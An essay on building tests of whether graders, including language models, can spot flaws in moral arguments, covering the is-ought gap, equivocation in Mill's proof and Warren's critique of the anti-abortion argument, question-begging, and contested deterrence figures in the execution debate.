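Cooper and colleagues' dataset includes the Aunt Dahlia argument, with the claim that it bridges the is-ought gap because both its premises are descriptive. Three experts rated critiques of it on scales from 0 to 1. One critique objects that the first premise, about what Aunt Dahlia believes, "already contains an 'ought'". The experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. Another critique objects to the premise that all her beliefs are true, because the argument needs that premise to imply that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The experts gave this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

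Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the bad critique 0.9 both for strength and overall, one of its largest errors on the dataset. In its written reasoning, the model acknowledged that the premise is grammatically descriptive but claimed that the content of the belief smuggles in a moral claim. This confuses reporting a moral belief with sharing it. The report that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline can be true even if he ought not to, and someone who thinks he ought not to, or that no moral claim is true, can accept it. By the model's reasoning, a historian who wrote that many Romans thought slavery permissible would be making a moral claim about slavery.

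Cooper and colleagues consider the error fairly typical because the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that techniques such as showing models worked examples could elicit more thorough reasoning, which prevented some of these failures. Much of the model's answer was still right. It correctly stated that the argument does not derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, but then faulted the wrong premise. A test that scored only the verdict on whether the argument succeeds would have marked the answer fully correct.

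The experts' low scores are safer to use as an answer key than their high ones. On any ethical view, reporting a belief doesn't commit anyone to it. According to the critique they rated highly, the premise about Aunt Dahlia's reliability is a moral claim, but Nelson offered the argument as a counterexample to Hume's law. A tester could use the item to catch graders who blame the report of her belief, but should hesitate to mark down a grader who sides with Nelson.

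### Charitable repair

The two-line argument for execution raises a different complication, which is that people often leave out premises and charitable readers supply them. Alasdair MacIntyre gave "this watch is inaccurate, so this is a bad watch" as a valid argument from a fact to an evaluation. Vallicella replies in *After MacIntyre* that the argument isn't formally valid until we add its unstated premise, that every inaccurate watch is a bad watch. R. M. Hare understood moral arguments in general this way. As Foot (1958) describes his view in *Moral Arguments*, a factual premise such as "this is stealing" supports a moral judgment only together with an evaluative premise about that kind of thing. A grader who reads like this will fill in the missing rule about punishment and may see no gap to report.

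This kind of repair is always possible. Take any argument and add the premise "if these premises are true, then this conclusion is true", and the conclusion follows. Even "tea-drinking is common in England, so the state ought to execute" becomes valid if one adds that the state ought to execute if tea-drinking is common in England. The repaired argument for execution contains this premise:

> If execution saves innocent lives, and no available alternative saves as many, then the state ought to execute.

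That is a contested moral premise. A utilitarian may find it too obvious to mention and pass the argument, while an opponent of the death penalty will notice that it is missing and report a defect. The test then measures graders' views on execution instead of their ability to spot a gap. The verdict can also depend on which premise a grader supplies. An unfriendly grader could supply a much stronger one than the argument needs, that the state ought to do whatever saves the most innocent lives, and object that it would require the state to kill a healthy person for their organs.

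Some graders may not regard the gap as a defect, even if nobody supplies the missing premise. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* defends the view that non-moral beliefs can justify moral ones by themselves, whether or not the moral belief follows deductively. Someone who holds this view could say that saving innocent lives is reason enough to execute. So if the tester asks whether the argument is good, competent graders can disagree about whether the missing premise is a flaw. But they can all accept that the conclusion does not follow logically from the stated premise.

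The tester therefore has to ask whether the conclusion follows from the stated premises, and forbid graders from silently adding others. The instruction might read: "Use only the premises written here, and add no moral assumption, however obvious. Does the conclusion follow by logic alone? If not, name a premise that would close the gap." The instruction includes "by logic alone" because some graders believe that basic moral truths hold in every possible situation. Without those words, a utilitarian who believes this might say that the conclusion follows, since it must be true whenever the premise is.

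The tester can use Pigden's and Schurz's replacements to show such a grader that the gap is real. The word "ought" appears only in the conclusion, so if the argument were logically valid, it would stay valid with another expression, such as "refuses to", in place of "ought to". But nobody thinks that if execution saves the most innocent lives, it follows that the state refuses to execute. A grader who counts "ought" as a logical word can keep it and replace "execute" instead, and nobody thinks it follows that the state ought to breed hedgehogs.

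The remaining premises must also be plainly factual. If the tester added that everything the justice minister believes about punishment is true, and that the minister believes the state ought to execute, the argument would have the same form as the Aunt Dahlia argument.

Scoring is then fairly simple. A grader has found the flaw if they write "nothing here connects saving lives with what the state ought to do" or "this assumes that the state ought to use whichever punishment saves the most lives, which is false". The tester can ignore "which is false" in the second answer. A grader who calls execution barbaric, or doubts that it saves lives, has not found the flaw. The hardest answer to score is "yes, it follows, since obviously the state should save lives". This grader has broken the instruction but named the missing premise, so the tester should decide before the test whether that counts,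 and apply the same decision to the mirrored argument against execution. In the unflawed versions, the opening rule applies again, so a grader who still reports a missing moral premise has raised a false alarm.

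## Equivocation in Mill's proof and in an argument about abortion

An argument can also have a gap because a word changes meaning along the way. This is equivocation: the argument relies on the same word or phrase in two places, with one meaning in the first and another in the second. The stock example about death and "the end of life" is too silly to mislead anyone. This one, invented for illustration, is a little better:

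1. Nobody does wrong by doing what they have a right to do.
2. Zoe has a right to mock her grandmother.
3. So Zoe does no wrong by mocking her grandmother.

"A right to do it" can mean that the law allows it or that morality does. The phrase has two senses and occurs twice, so the argument has four readings. Three of them matter:

| Sense of "right" | First premise | Second premise | Does the conclusion follow? |
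|---|---|---|---|
| Legal both times | Doubtful | True | Yes |
| Moral both times | True | Doubtful | Yes |
| Moral, then legal | True | True | No |

The fourth reading combines the two doubtful premises. The argument seems good because a reader takes each premise in the sense that makes it true, as in the last row, and then judges the inference as if the term had kept one sense. Longer arguments have many more readings. For example, a term with three senses that occurs four times gives 81 readings, only three of which use the same sense throughout.

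To show that an argument equivocates, a critic has to show both that a word is ambiguous and that every reading of the argument has a doubtful premise or an invalid step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the result of equivocation as a non sequitur, a conclusion that does not follow, but an author can answer that charge by insisting that they used the word in the same sense throughout. The step is then valid, so the critic has to attack a premise instead, and in ethics that premise is often a contested moral claim.

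### Mill on the visible and the desirable

The most famous alleged equivocation in ethics is in chapter 4 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill wants to show that happiness, and nothing else, is desirable for its own sake. He argues that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. Similarly, he argues, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Since each person desires their own happiness, Mill concludes that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".

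G. E. Moore attacked this argument in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "ought to be desired" or "deserves to be desired", not "able to be desired". Similarly, "detestable" means "ought to be detested". People can have bad desires, and Moore points out that Mill elsewhere calls some objects of desire better and nobler than others.

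Moore's objection fits the pattern in the table. If "desirable" means "something people can desire" throughout, Mill has proved his conclusion, but it is too weak to establish how anyone should live. If it means "something people ought to desire" throughout, the conclusion is what a utilitarian needs, but the comparison with "visible" no longer supports it. The proof seems to succeed only because Mill starts with the first meaning and ends with the second.

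Moore calls the mistake the naturalistic fallacy, which is a different and more controversial charge than equivocation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, Moore held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyze in non-moral terms, and that anyone who tries commits this fallacy. A hedonist who believes that goodness is identical to pleasure will deny that trying is a mistake. But the same hedonist can agree that an argument proves nothing if it switches between two meanings of "desirable", so equivocation is the better candidate for an uncontroversial flaw.

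Critics find a second ambiguity in Mill's move from each person's happiness to everyone's, because "all persons" can mean each person separately or everyone together. Millgram (2000), in *Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility*, compares the move, on the usual reading, to assuming that a pay rise is good for Boeing because it is good for each of Boeing's workers. Mill explained in an 1868 letter that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these goods must be a good too. That settles what he meant by "all", but a critic can still ask why different people's goods should add up.

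### Evidence instead of deduction

Mill's defenders start from what he says about proof. He opens Chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* by saying that questions about ultimate ends cannot be settled by proof in the ordinary sense. In Chapter 1, he had described a "larger meaning of the word proof", which covers any considerations that could lead a rational person to accept or reject a doctrine. Everett Hall defended Mill in a 1949 article, *The "Proof" of Utility in Bentham and Mill*, aiming to correct "a grave historical injustice" and to revive a distinction of method that other philosophers had neglected. If Mill never meant to deduce "people ought to desire happiness" from "people desire happiness", the objection that this deduction fails does not apply to his argument.

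But if Mill's argument equivocates, it is poor evidence even though he disclaims a strict proof. Millgram complains that commentators use Mill's remark as an excuse for holding the argument to a lower standard. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility*, also insists that the argument must be reasonable, whatever Mill calls it. A defender therefore has to explain how desiring something could be evidence that it is worth desiring.

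Sayre-McCord's explanation relies on a closer comparison with the senses. If a ball looks red, that is some reason to think it is red, although being red is not the same thing as looking red to someone. Desire could give people evidence about value in the same way, provided that to desire something is to see it as good. Orsi, in *Mill's Proof and the Guise of the Good*, reconstructs the argument in roughly these steps:

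1. Whatever we desire appears desirable to us.
2. The way things appear is normally some evidence of how they are, though other evidence can defeat it.
3. We desire our own happiness as an end.
4. So we have some evidence that our own happiness is desirable as an end.

On Sayre-McCord's reading, "desirable" means "worth desiring" in every line of the proof, so Mill doesn't equivocate. Sayre-McCord also thinks this reading respects the rule that a conclusion about value needs a premise about value. An outsider who says that people desire happiness is only describing their psychology. But a person who desires happiness already sees it as good, and the evidence is what that person sees, that happiness is good, not the fact that they see it that way.

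One weakness of this version is that Mill compares "desirable" with "visible", not with "red", and as Orsi observes, it is odd to say that an object we see appears visible to us. Orsi suggests that calling something visible amounts to saying that it is really there, so Mill would be comparing two steps from appearance to reality. The first line of the reconstruction is also open to dispute. Mill describes people who feel a strong impulse to throw themselves off a precipice, though the fall does not appear good to them. Orsi replies that such impulses are not genuine desires. Even if all four lines are true, they do not support Mill's claim that desire is the *only* evidence of what is desirable. Orsi asks whether, if nobody minded people destroying trees for fun, there could be no other evidence that it was undesirable. Sayre-McCord calls the defense "more than half-hearted" but not full-hearted,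 mainly because of doubts about the psychology that Mill's proof requires.

Other defenders read the passage differently. Seth (1908), in *The Alleged Fallacies in Mill's "Utilitarianism"*, takes Mill to rely on the principle that we can only be obliged to desire what we are able to desire. If happiness is the only thing people can desire as an end, it is the only candidate for what they ought to desire. This reading gives the "can" sense of "desirable" a legitimate role in the argument, but Sayre-McCord objects that it selects happiness only because there is no alternative, without giving a positive reason to think happiness good. Millgram argues that both of Mill's steps are deductively valid but do not fit together, because the theory of practical reasoning behind them is incoherent. *Mill's proof* (2002) also interprets the argument as a valid deduction. Boone (2025), in *Desire as a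 Way of Knowing What Is Good*, surveys several of these readings and proposes that Mill saw desire as a faculty of moral perception, or something close to one, which can err as eyesight can.

Introductory texts also disagree. LibreTexts' *Mill's Utilitarian Proof* presents Moore's objection as a plain refutation and gives the example that a person can desire to kill someone. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) concludes that the proof perhaps contains no clumsy mistakes.

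Everyone in this debate agrees that equivocation is a flaw, but they disagree about whether Mill equivocated, and they do not divide according to their ethical theories. Moore, like Mill, judged actions by their consequences. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, objected to Mill's second step because many people's desires for their own shares of happiness do not add up to anyone's desire for the whole. So a type of defect can be uncontroversial even when people dispute for more than a century whether a particular argument has it.

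A tester should therefore leave Mill's passage out. Labeling it flawed would penalize a grader who independently reached Sayre-McCord's reading, and labeling it unflawed would count a false alarm against a grader who agreed with Moore. The passage is also so well known that a language model could name the alleged fallacy from memory without examining the argument.

### Two senses of "human"

The second case is an argument on which graders are much more likely to divide by ethical view. Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, sets out the traditional argument against abortion like this:

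1. Killing an innocent human being is wrong.
2. Every fetus is an innocent human being.
3. So killing a fetus is wrong.

Mary Anne Warren distinguishes two senses of "human". In the genetic sense, a human being is a member of our species. In the moral sense, a human being is a member of the moral community, which Warren defines as all beings with full and equal moral rights. Warren thinks the first premise is self-evident only in the moral sense, while the second avoids begging the question only in the genetic sense. If "human" has the same sense in both premises, one of them begs the question, and if the sense changes, the conclusion does not follow. *Mary Anne Warren*, a set of University of Maryland course notes, says more mildly that one premise is "questionable" if the sense stays the same.

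Warren's main target was John Noonan, who defended a version of the Catholic position in 1968. Noonan argued that whoever is conceived by human beings is human, and pointed to the fetus's full genetic code and its potential for rational thought. Warren replies that the genetic code shows only that a fetus is human in the genetic sense. Noonan would also need an argument that whatever is genetically human is morally human, and Warren finds none.

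An opponent of abortion can answer by stating that missing claim openly:

1. It is wrong to kill any innocent member of the human species.
2. A fetus is an innocent member of the human species.
3. So it is wrong to kill a fetus.

The argument is now valid, and "human" has its genetic sense in both premises. Most people on either side can accept the second premise, since a fetus belongs to our species and has done nothing wrong. The first premise is a contested moral claim, but people accept it for serious reasons, for instance because it protects newborn babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities.

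Warren rejects it, arguing that the moral community consists of persons and that a fetus lacks the characteristics of a person. Warren says this ought to be obvious to friends and foes of abortion alike, but Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, objects that personhood is less clearly central to full moral rights than Warren supposes. Judith Thomson raised a different objection to the traditional argument. Suppose you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months. Thomson argued that you may disconnect yourself even though the violinist has a right to life. Warren doubts that the comparison covers most pregnancies, since you did nothing to bring about the violinist's predicament.

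The restated argument therefore has real opponents, but they reject a moral claim and do not need to say that any word has changed its meaning. Readers will disagree about whether the original argument equivocates. A reader who believes that every member of the species has a right to life will take "human" in the genetic sense both times and find nothing wrong. A reader who thinks rights depend on consciousness or reason will find the first premise plausible only in the moral sense, and will notice the shift. A tester who planted this argument as an equivocation would be partly measuring graders' views on abortion. The tester would also be rewarding graders who had seen the diagnosis before, because it is standard teaching. A student summary from Oxford University Press, for example, sets out Warren's two senses.

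Supporters of abortion can make an argument with the same weakness. Suppose one argues that a fetus has no right to life because only persons have that right and the courts do not count a fetus as a person. "Person" seems to shift from a moral sense to a legal one. If it has the legal sense throughout, the argument implies that enslaved people had no right to life wherever the law denied that they were persons, which its author would surely reject. The author can instead drop the appeal to the courts and claim that a fetus is not a person in the moral sense, but that is again a contested moral premise.

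### When nobody can rescue the argument

These cases suggest that an equivocation is an uncontroversial flaw only if no single reading of the ambiguous term makes the argument valid with premises its author would accept. The condition refers to the author because graders accept different moral premises. If the author has ruled out every consistent reading, even a grader who likes the conclusion cannot rescue the argument by choosing one.

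The condition is harder to meet than it looks. The argument about Zoe fails it, because anyone who offers that argument presumably believes that Zoe does no wrong. They would therefore accept the second premise in its moral sense, that morality allows Zoe to mock her grandmother. On that reading, the argument is valid and its author accepts both premises. It is still a poor argument, because the second premise assumes what the author set out to prove, but that flaw is question-begging rather than equivocation. The traditional argument against abortion fails the condition in the same way, because its author accepts that fetuses have full moral rights.

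The tester can solve this problem by having the author reject the consistent readings in the passage itself. It also helps to use a word whose senses both concern facts. In the two execution arguments, "dangerous" can do the job. Both passages open with the same text:

> The courts class everyone they convict of murder as dangerous and give them all the same punishment. Some people still commit murder, whatever that punishment is. Its effect on convicted murderers does not show how well it protects innocent people, because punishments also deter some people who have never killed.

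The case against execution then supports its premise about life imprisonment like this:

1. Life imprisonment keeps every dangerous person from killing members of the public.
2. Any punishment that keeps every dangerous person from killing members of the public protects the public as well as any other punishment does.
3. So life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does.

And the case for execution supports its premise about saving lives like this:

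1. Execution keeps every dangerous person from killing innocent people, and no available alternative does.
2. Any punishment that keeps every dangerous person from killing innocent people, when no available alternative does, saves more innocent lives than any available alternative.
3. So execution saves more innocent lives than any available alternative.

The first premise of each argument is plausible if "dangerous" has the meaning courts give it. Prison separates convicted murderers from the public, and the dead cannot kill, whereas prisoners occasionally kill a guard. The second premise is plausible if "dangerous" covers everyone who would kill unless stopped, since a punishment that stopped all of them would prevent every murder.

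Neither sense works in every premise. In the courts' sense, the second premises imply that a punishment's effect on convicted murderers determines how well it protects people, which contradicts the opening text. In the wider sense, the first premises imply that nobody commits murder anymore, which also contradicts it. A grader can see these contradictions without deciding whether execution is wrong or deters murder, and both conclusions could still be true.

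The opening text makes the flaw easier to find, but it also gives the test an answer that graders on both sides have to accept. Without the text's last sentence, a grader who believes that prison deters as well as execution could accept the second premise of the case against execution, read in the courts' sense, and reasonably report no flaw.

Graders can describe the flaw correctly in several ways. One may say that "dangerous" first means convicted murderers and then means anyone who would kill. Another may say that the first premise covers only people the courts have caught, while the second must cover everyone. A third may keep the courts' sense fixed and object that the second premise then contradicts the opening text. A grader who only says that "dangerous" is vague has not found the flaw, because they have not identified two senses or shown that the argument depends on both.

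To measure false alarms, the tester can write versions of both arguments that repeat "dangerous" without equivocating. Each could keep the same opening text, then add that the prison service keeps a file on every dangerous person and conclude that it keeps a file on everyone the courts convict of murder. The word is as ambiguous as before, but the conclusion follows if both uses have the courts' sense. A grader who reports equivocation there has noticed an ambiguous word without checking whether the argument depends on the ambiguity.

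## Question-begging and the claim that execution is murder

When "right" has its moral sense throughout, the argument about Zoe and her grandmother is valid, but it begs the question because its second premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. The phrase "begging the question" comes from ancient Greek debating contests, in which one party had to prove a thesis by getting the other to concede premises. As Šuster explains in *Begging the Question* (2020), a debater who asked the other party to concede the thesis itself was begging for the question at issue.

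The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example about the death penalty:

1. Capital punishment requires an act of murdering human beings.
2. So capital punishment is wrong.

The argument becomes valid if we add that whatever requires murder is wrong. Hardly anyone will object to the addition, since "murder" usually means a killing that is wrong. But people who support the death penalty think execution is a justified killing, so they deny that it is murder. According to the encyclopedia, the author wrongly treats this open question as settled.

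The same entry quotes an argument from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately that unbounded freedom of speech must be good for the state because it is in the community's interest for everyone to have unlimited liberty to express their opinions. The premise restates the conclusion in different words.

A grader asked only whether the conclusion follows should find nothing wrong with Whately's argument, or with the argument about execution once it includes the extra premise. The encyclopedia therefore describes begging the question as an epistemic fault, not a logical one, meaning that the argument gives nobody a reason to believe its conclusion. Philosophers disagree about how to define this fault, and whether the claim that execution is murder begs the question depends on which definition is used.

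### What the other party has granted

On dialectical accounts, an argument begs the question if it relies on a premise that the other party has not granted. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, starts from the idea that an argument should give someone who doubts its conclusion a reason to accept it. Its premises must therefore be claims that this person has accepted, or is ready to accept, independently of the conclusion. One attraction of the account is that someone assessing an argument can check what people have said without knowing what they privately believe.

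Suppose Ruth opposes the death penalty and Sam supports it. If Ruth tells Sam that execution is wrong because it is murder, she begs the question, because Sam will not call execution murder until he stops thinking it is justified. If she says the same thing to Tom, who called execution murder earlier but still hesitates to condemn it, she does not beg the question, because she is drawing out a consequence of what he said.

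A grader reading the argument has no particular listener, such as Sam or Tom, to judge it against. Graders will most easily imagine themselves as the listener, so those who support execution will probably object that nobody has granted the premise, while those who oppose it may not question the premise because they already accept it. Whether they report a flaw is therefore likely to depend on their view of execution.

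The account also needs some limit, or every disputed premise would beg the question. In a letter that Šuster quotes, the philosopher David Lewis wrote that an argument doesn't beg the question just because an opponent is free to deny a premise, or even probably would. Lewis suggested that people in a discussion can challenge a claim, and that a rule forbids using challenged claims as premises, presumably to avoid deadlock. Šuster adds that the deadlock occurs because the listener's doubt about the conclusion already discredits the evidence for the premise, so repeating that evidence doesn't advance the discussion.

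### What the premise depends on

Other philosophers define begging the question without referring to a discussion. *Two Accounts of Begging the Question* (Ritola, 2009) compares two such epistemic accounts. On John Biro's objective account, an argument begs the question if nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without already being justified in believing the conclusion. Whately's argument begs the question by this definition, whoever reads it.

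Whether it is circular to argue that execution is wrong because it is murder depends on what "murder" means. If it means wrongful killing, nobody can establish that execution is murder without establishing that it is wrong, and opponents of execution should admit the flaw as readily as supporters. But an opponent might use "murder" for any planned killing of a person who poses no immediate threat, and could then show that execution is murder just by describing an execution. The argument would not be circular, but it would rest on the contested moral premise that every such killing is wrong.

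In *A System of Logic*, Mill recommends exposing a question-begging argument by challenging the reasoner to prove the premises. If Ruth defends the claim that execution is murder by calling it a wrongful killing, she has argued in a circle, but if she calls it the planned killing of a helpless prisoner, she has offered a new argument. The two lines in the encyclopedia contain neither answer, so a grader has to guess, and graders who already agree with Ruth may well guess more charitably.

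On the subjective account, whether an argument begs the question depends on the arguer's own reasons. As Ritola reports, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued in 1999 that an argument is only a set of premises and a conclusion and has no purpose of its own, but people use arguments for purposes such as justifying a claim. A use of an argument begs the question if the arguer's belief in a premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on their reason for believing it. For example, someone who has checked the municipal records can legitimately argue, "Jones is a man who has never married, so Jones is a bachelor". Another person who offers the same argument is arguing in a circle if they assumed from Jones's appearance that he is a bachelor, inferred that he has never married, and then forgot where that belief came from.

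Two opponents of execution could also call it murder for different reasons. One decides that execution is wrong and then calls it murder because of that. The other compares it with a gang's revenge killing, concludes that they are the same kind of act, and therefore condemns execution. On the subjective account, only the first begs the question, but a grader who saw only the two-line argument couldn't tell which of them wrote it. The grader could say only that whether it begs the question depends on why the author believes the premise.

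An argument clearly begs the question when its premise just restates its conclusion. Sinnott-Armstrong imagines a lawyer who has presented strong evidence of a client's innocence but whose closing argument is just "My client is innocent, because she is." The lawyer may have excellent reasons to believe the premise. The closing argument still begs the question because it is meant to justify the conclusion, and since the premise and conclusion are identical, the lawyer cannot have a reason for the premise that is independent of the reason for the conclusion.

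### Robinson's denial

Richard Robinson argued in 1971 that begging the question is not a fault. He held that the only proper ways to condemn an argument are to say that its conclusion does not follow or that a premise is untrue. He called the ban on begging the question "merely a rule of an old fashioned competitive game".

Robinson's view fits the argument about execution quite well. Sam can say the premise is false, Ruth can say it is true, and a charge of begging the question seems to add little to their disagreement. The view is less convincing about Whately's argument, because a reader who firmly believes in free speech, and so accepts both the premise and the inference, can still notice that the argument contains no reason for the belief.

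Roy Sorensen answered Robinson with a joke that is also an argument. Its only premise is that begging the question is a fallacy, and its conclusion is the same claim again. Robinson cannot object that this begs the question without admitting that the fallacy exists. But, as Caravello points out in *Breaking out of the Circle*, he can simply deny the premise, as his position already requires. Caravello therefore tries another argument, which runs roughly as follows:

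1. A deduction deserves condemnation if and only if it is invalid or unsound.
2. This deduction deserves condemnation.
3. So this deduction is invalid or unsound.

The first premise is Robinson's own view. If the second premise is also true, the conclusion is true, and since both premises are true, the deduction must be invalid. But it is an ordinary case of modus ponens, which is valid. If the second premise is false, the deduction does not deserve condemnation, so by the first premise it is sound, and its second premise is true after all. Caravello concludes that the deduction is plainly bad, but not in either of the ways Robinson allows. However, the difficulty may come more from self-reference than from Robinson's view, because the deduction refers to itself much as "this sentence is false" does, a resemblance Caravello acknowledges.

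A simpler reply is that anyone who accepts repetition as support must also accept it from an opponent. "Execution is wrong, because it is wrong" and "execution is right, because it is right" have the same form. Robinson could answer that one of them has a false premise. That is true, but people who disagree about execution need arguments because they disagree about which premise is false. Restatement therefore plausibly meets the standard of indispensability.

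Sorensen mentions a few odd exceptions. In one, the premise and the conclusion are both the claim that at least one argument is typed in black ink. This argument seems to support its conclusion, provided that someone has typed it in black ink. Typing a claim about punishment does not make it true, so a tester can safely ignore such cases. If graders agree with Robinson, the tester can avoid the words "flaw" and "fallacy" and ask whether any sentence offered as a reason makes the same claim as the sentence it is meant to support. Robinson could answer that question without giving up his view, which has nothing to do with execution.

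### Whether every valid argument begs the question

The ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus raised a worry, which Mill later took up, that would make the charge of question-begging worthless by applying it to every valid argument. Mill's example appears in a chapter reprinted by The Logic Museum, a website on the history of logic: all men are mortal; the Duke of Wellington is a man; so the Duke of Wellington is mortal. The Duke was still alive when Mill wrote this. Mill thought that nobody could be certain that all men are mortal without already being certain about each of them, including the Duke. He concluded that the real evidence is the deaths of John, Thomas and many others, and that the general premise is a note people keep of what those deaths entitle them to infer.

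Edward Buckner, who introduces the chapter on the site, calls Mill's reasoning "an astonishingly bad argument". An examiner who has marked anonymous papers can know that every candidate passed without knowing that Susan was a candidate. On learning that she was, the examiner can work out something new, that Susan passed. In a similar example from Ritola, scientists can use other scientific knowledge to justify the claim that all metal expands when heated, without testing the particular piece in front of them.

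Šuster prefers a reply from Frank Jackson, who held that stating a premise lets the audience borrow the speaker's evidence for it. For example, someone might doubt that Fred is wealthy, given his modest lifestyle, and then hear that he is an expert tax lawyer and that expert tax lawyers are wealthy. These premises entail that Fred is wealthy, but they also give the doubter access to evidence that his lifestyle does not discredit. Jackson thought an argument begs the question when any sane audience that doubted its conclusion would have background beliefs that deprive the evidence for its premises of any force.

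"Execution is murder" probably fails Jackson's test when Ruth says it to Sam, who already knows that execution is a deliberate killing and learns nothing from a harsher name for it. But Šuster warns that the notion of a sane audience is elusive. An undecided listener might give some weight to a prison warden who had carried out executions and come to regard them as murder. Competent graders could therefore disagree about the example even if they all used Jackson's test.

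The replies to Mill matter for the unflawed versions of the two execution arguments. People can accept the opening rules before they know whether execution meets the conditions in them, just as the examiner can know that everyone passed before hearing of Susan. So the arguments do not beg the question merely by being valid. Some graders may still complain that they do, and in a test that complaint is a false alarm. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan, whom Šuster quotes, suspected that the opposite fallacy, wrongly accusing an argument of begging the question, was more common than begging the question itself. He thought many people make this accusation as soon as they see that a premise would establish a conclusion they reject.

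### Loaded words on both sides

"Murder" is an example of what Jeremy Bentham called "question-begging appellatives", names that assume the answer to a question while seeming only to state it. Mill's political example is "innovation". The word means only a change to something new, so defenders of a good reform could hardly deny that it was an innovation, but in Mill's day the word had become a term of abuse and the admission counted against them. Mill also cites a passage in which Cicero asks whether desires kept within limits are vices. Cicero's word for desire, *cupiditas*, already implies vice, and he mockingly compares a person with such desires to an adulterer who practices moderation. Mill adds that Cicero was really criticizing a choice of word, though many others have used the same move as a serious argument.

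Supporters of execution also use loaded words. The argument "Execution is justice for murderers, so it is right" assumes that murderers deserve to die, which many opponents deny. A tester could therefore plant "murder" in an argument against execution and "justice" in a matching argument for it, but the flaw would still be controversial. If graders noticed only the loaded word that offended them, supporters and opponents would each find one of the two flaws, and their equal detection rates of 50 percent would mostly reflect their politics.

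The tester can do better by fixing the meaning of the word and naming the audience. For the first argument, the instructions might read:

In this exchange, "murder" means wrongful killing. The author is writing to a reader who thinks execution is justified, and gives no independent reason to call it murder. The reader would have to give up their view of execution before they could accept the premise that it is murder.

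The answer is no, and an opponent of the death penalty can give it without conceding anything about execution. The argument about justice needs matching instructions that define "justice" as punishment that it is right to inflict and specify a reader who thinks it wrong to inflict death. The drawback is that such instructions almost point out the flaw. They also change the task, since the graders now have to reason from the position of someone they may disagree with.

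### A restated reason in both execution arguments

Restatement needs no named audience, and the tester can plant it in a factual step, leaving the opening moral rules alone. The case against execution would defend its premise about prison like this:

> Life imprisonment protects the public as well as execution does, because the public gets as much protection from life imprisonment as from execution.

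The case for execution would defend its premise about saving lives like this:

> Execution saves more innocent lives than any available alternative. The reason is that every available alternative saves fewer innocent lives than execution does.

In each passage, either sentence is true only if the other is. Whately's example is slightly easier to dispute, because his conclusion is about the state and his premise is about the community. A pedantic grader could say that free speech might benefit a community while weakening its state. That objection doesn't apply to the execution passages, where graders can see the repetition whether or not they think execution deters murder.

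Longer circles look more natural but are harder to plant. Walton gives the standard example of a bank manager who asks Smith for a credit reference. Smith names Jones, and when the manager asks how anyone can know that Jones is trustworthy, Smith offers to vouch for him. Mill finds a circle in the reasoning of some writers on ethics, who call conduct wrong because it offends the natural feelings of mankind. When someone reports having no such feeling, they reply that this person's feelings are unhealthy. A link in such arguments may also have support from outside the circle. Walton describes a chain of references that returns to its starting point but does not seem to beg the question, because an independent source backs one of the people in it. A grader who thinks of such a source may reasonably decline to report a flaw.

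The tester should count a detection only if the grader identifies the two sentences and says that the second gives no reason for the first because it only repeats it. "This begs the question" is not enough on its own, since a grader might mean only that they reject the opening rule. "There is no evidence for this" is not enough either, because it applies equally to the original arguments, which make the same factual claims without support.

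The unflawed versions can keep both sentences and replace "The reason is that" with "In other words". The second sentence then restates the first to make it clearer, not to support it, so the author isn't begging the question. A grader who still reports circular reasoning has noticed the repetition but not checked its purpose.

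## False factual claims and the deterrence argument for execution

An argument can be valid, use its words consistently and avoid assuming its conclusion, yet still fail because a premise is false. Graders of every ethical view have reason to want the facts right, but this flaw is harder to plant than it may seem because experts often dispute the facts that matter most in moral arguments, including whether execution deters murder.

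Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that if execution prevents enough murders, it may be obligatory and not just permissible. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each execution prevents about eighteen murders, and no available alternative prevents as many. (Factual)
2. A government that lets preventable murders happen is as responsible for those deaths as if it had acted to cause them. (Moral)
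3. A government ought not to be responsible for many innocent deaths when it could avoid them by executing far fewer murderers. (Moral)
4. So a government ought to have the death penalty.

Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule, then law professors at the University of Chicago, mostly defend the premise about responsibility. They doubt that a government can excuse itself by appealing to the common view that killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing, because a government is always choosing one policy or another. A governor who did little about domestic violence, for example, could not escape blame by calling this a mere failure to act. They also point out that moral theories with a strict rule against killing usually allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, and find it plausible that saving eighteen lives is enough.

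Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, doubts the evidence on deterrence but attacks the premise about responsibility, arguing that failing to deter a murder is not morally equivalent to an execution because an execution is a purposeful killing. *Is Capital Punishment Immoral Even If It Deters Murder?* accepts the evidence for the sake of argument and replies that, in the United States today, considerations of justice outweigh the lives saved. Both papers dispute contested moral premises, so a tester who wants a false factual claim has to look at the estimate that each execution prevents eighteen murders.

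### Eighteen murders per execution

The figure comes from Dezhbakhsh, Rubin and Shepherd (2003), who estimated that each execution results in eighteen fewer murders, plus or minus ten. They used data from 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Such data are hard to interpret because a state may execute more people because murder is rising, or may lengthen prison sentences at the same time. Dezhbakhsh and colleagues therefore looked only at changes in punishment that went along with police payrolls, court spending, prison admissions and the Republican share of the presidential vote. Economists call these factors instrumental variables. The method works only if they affect murder solely through arrests, death sentences and executions.

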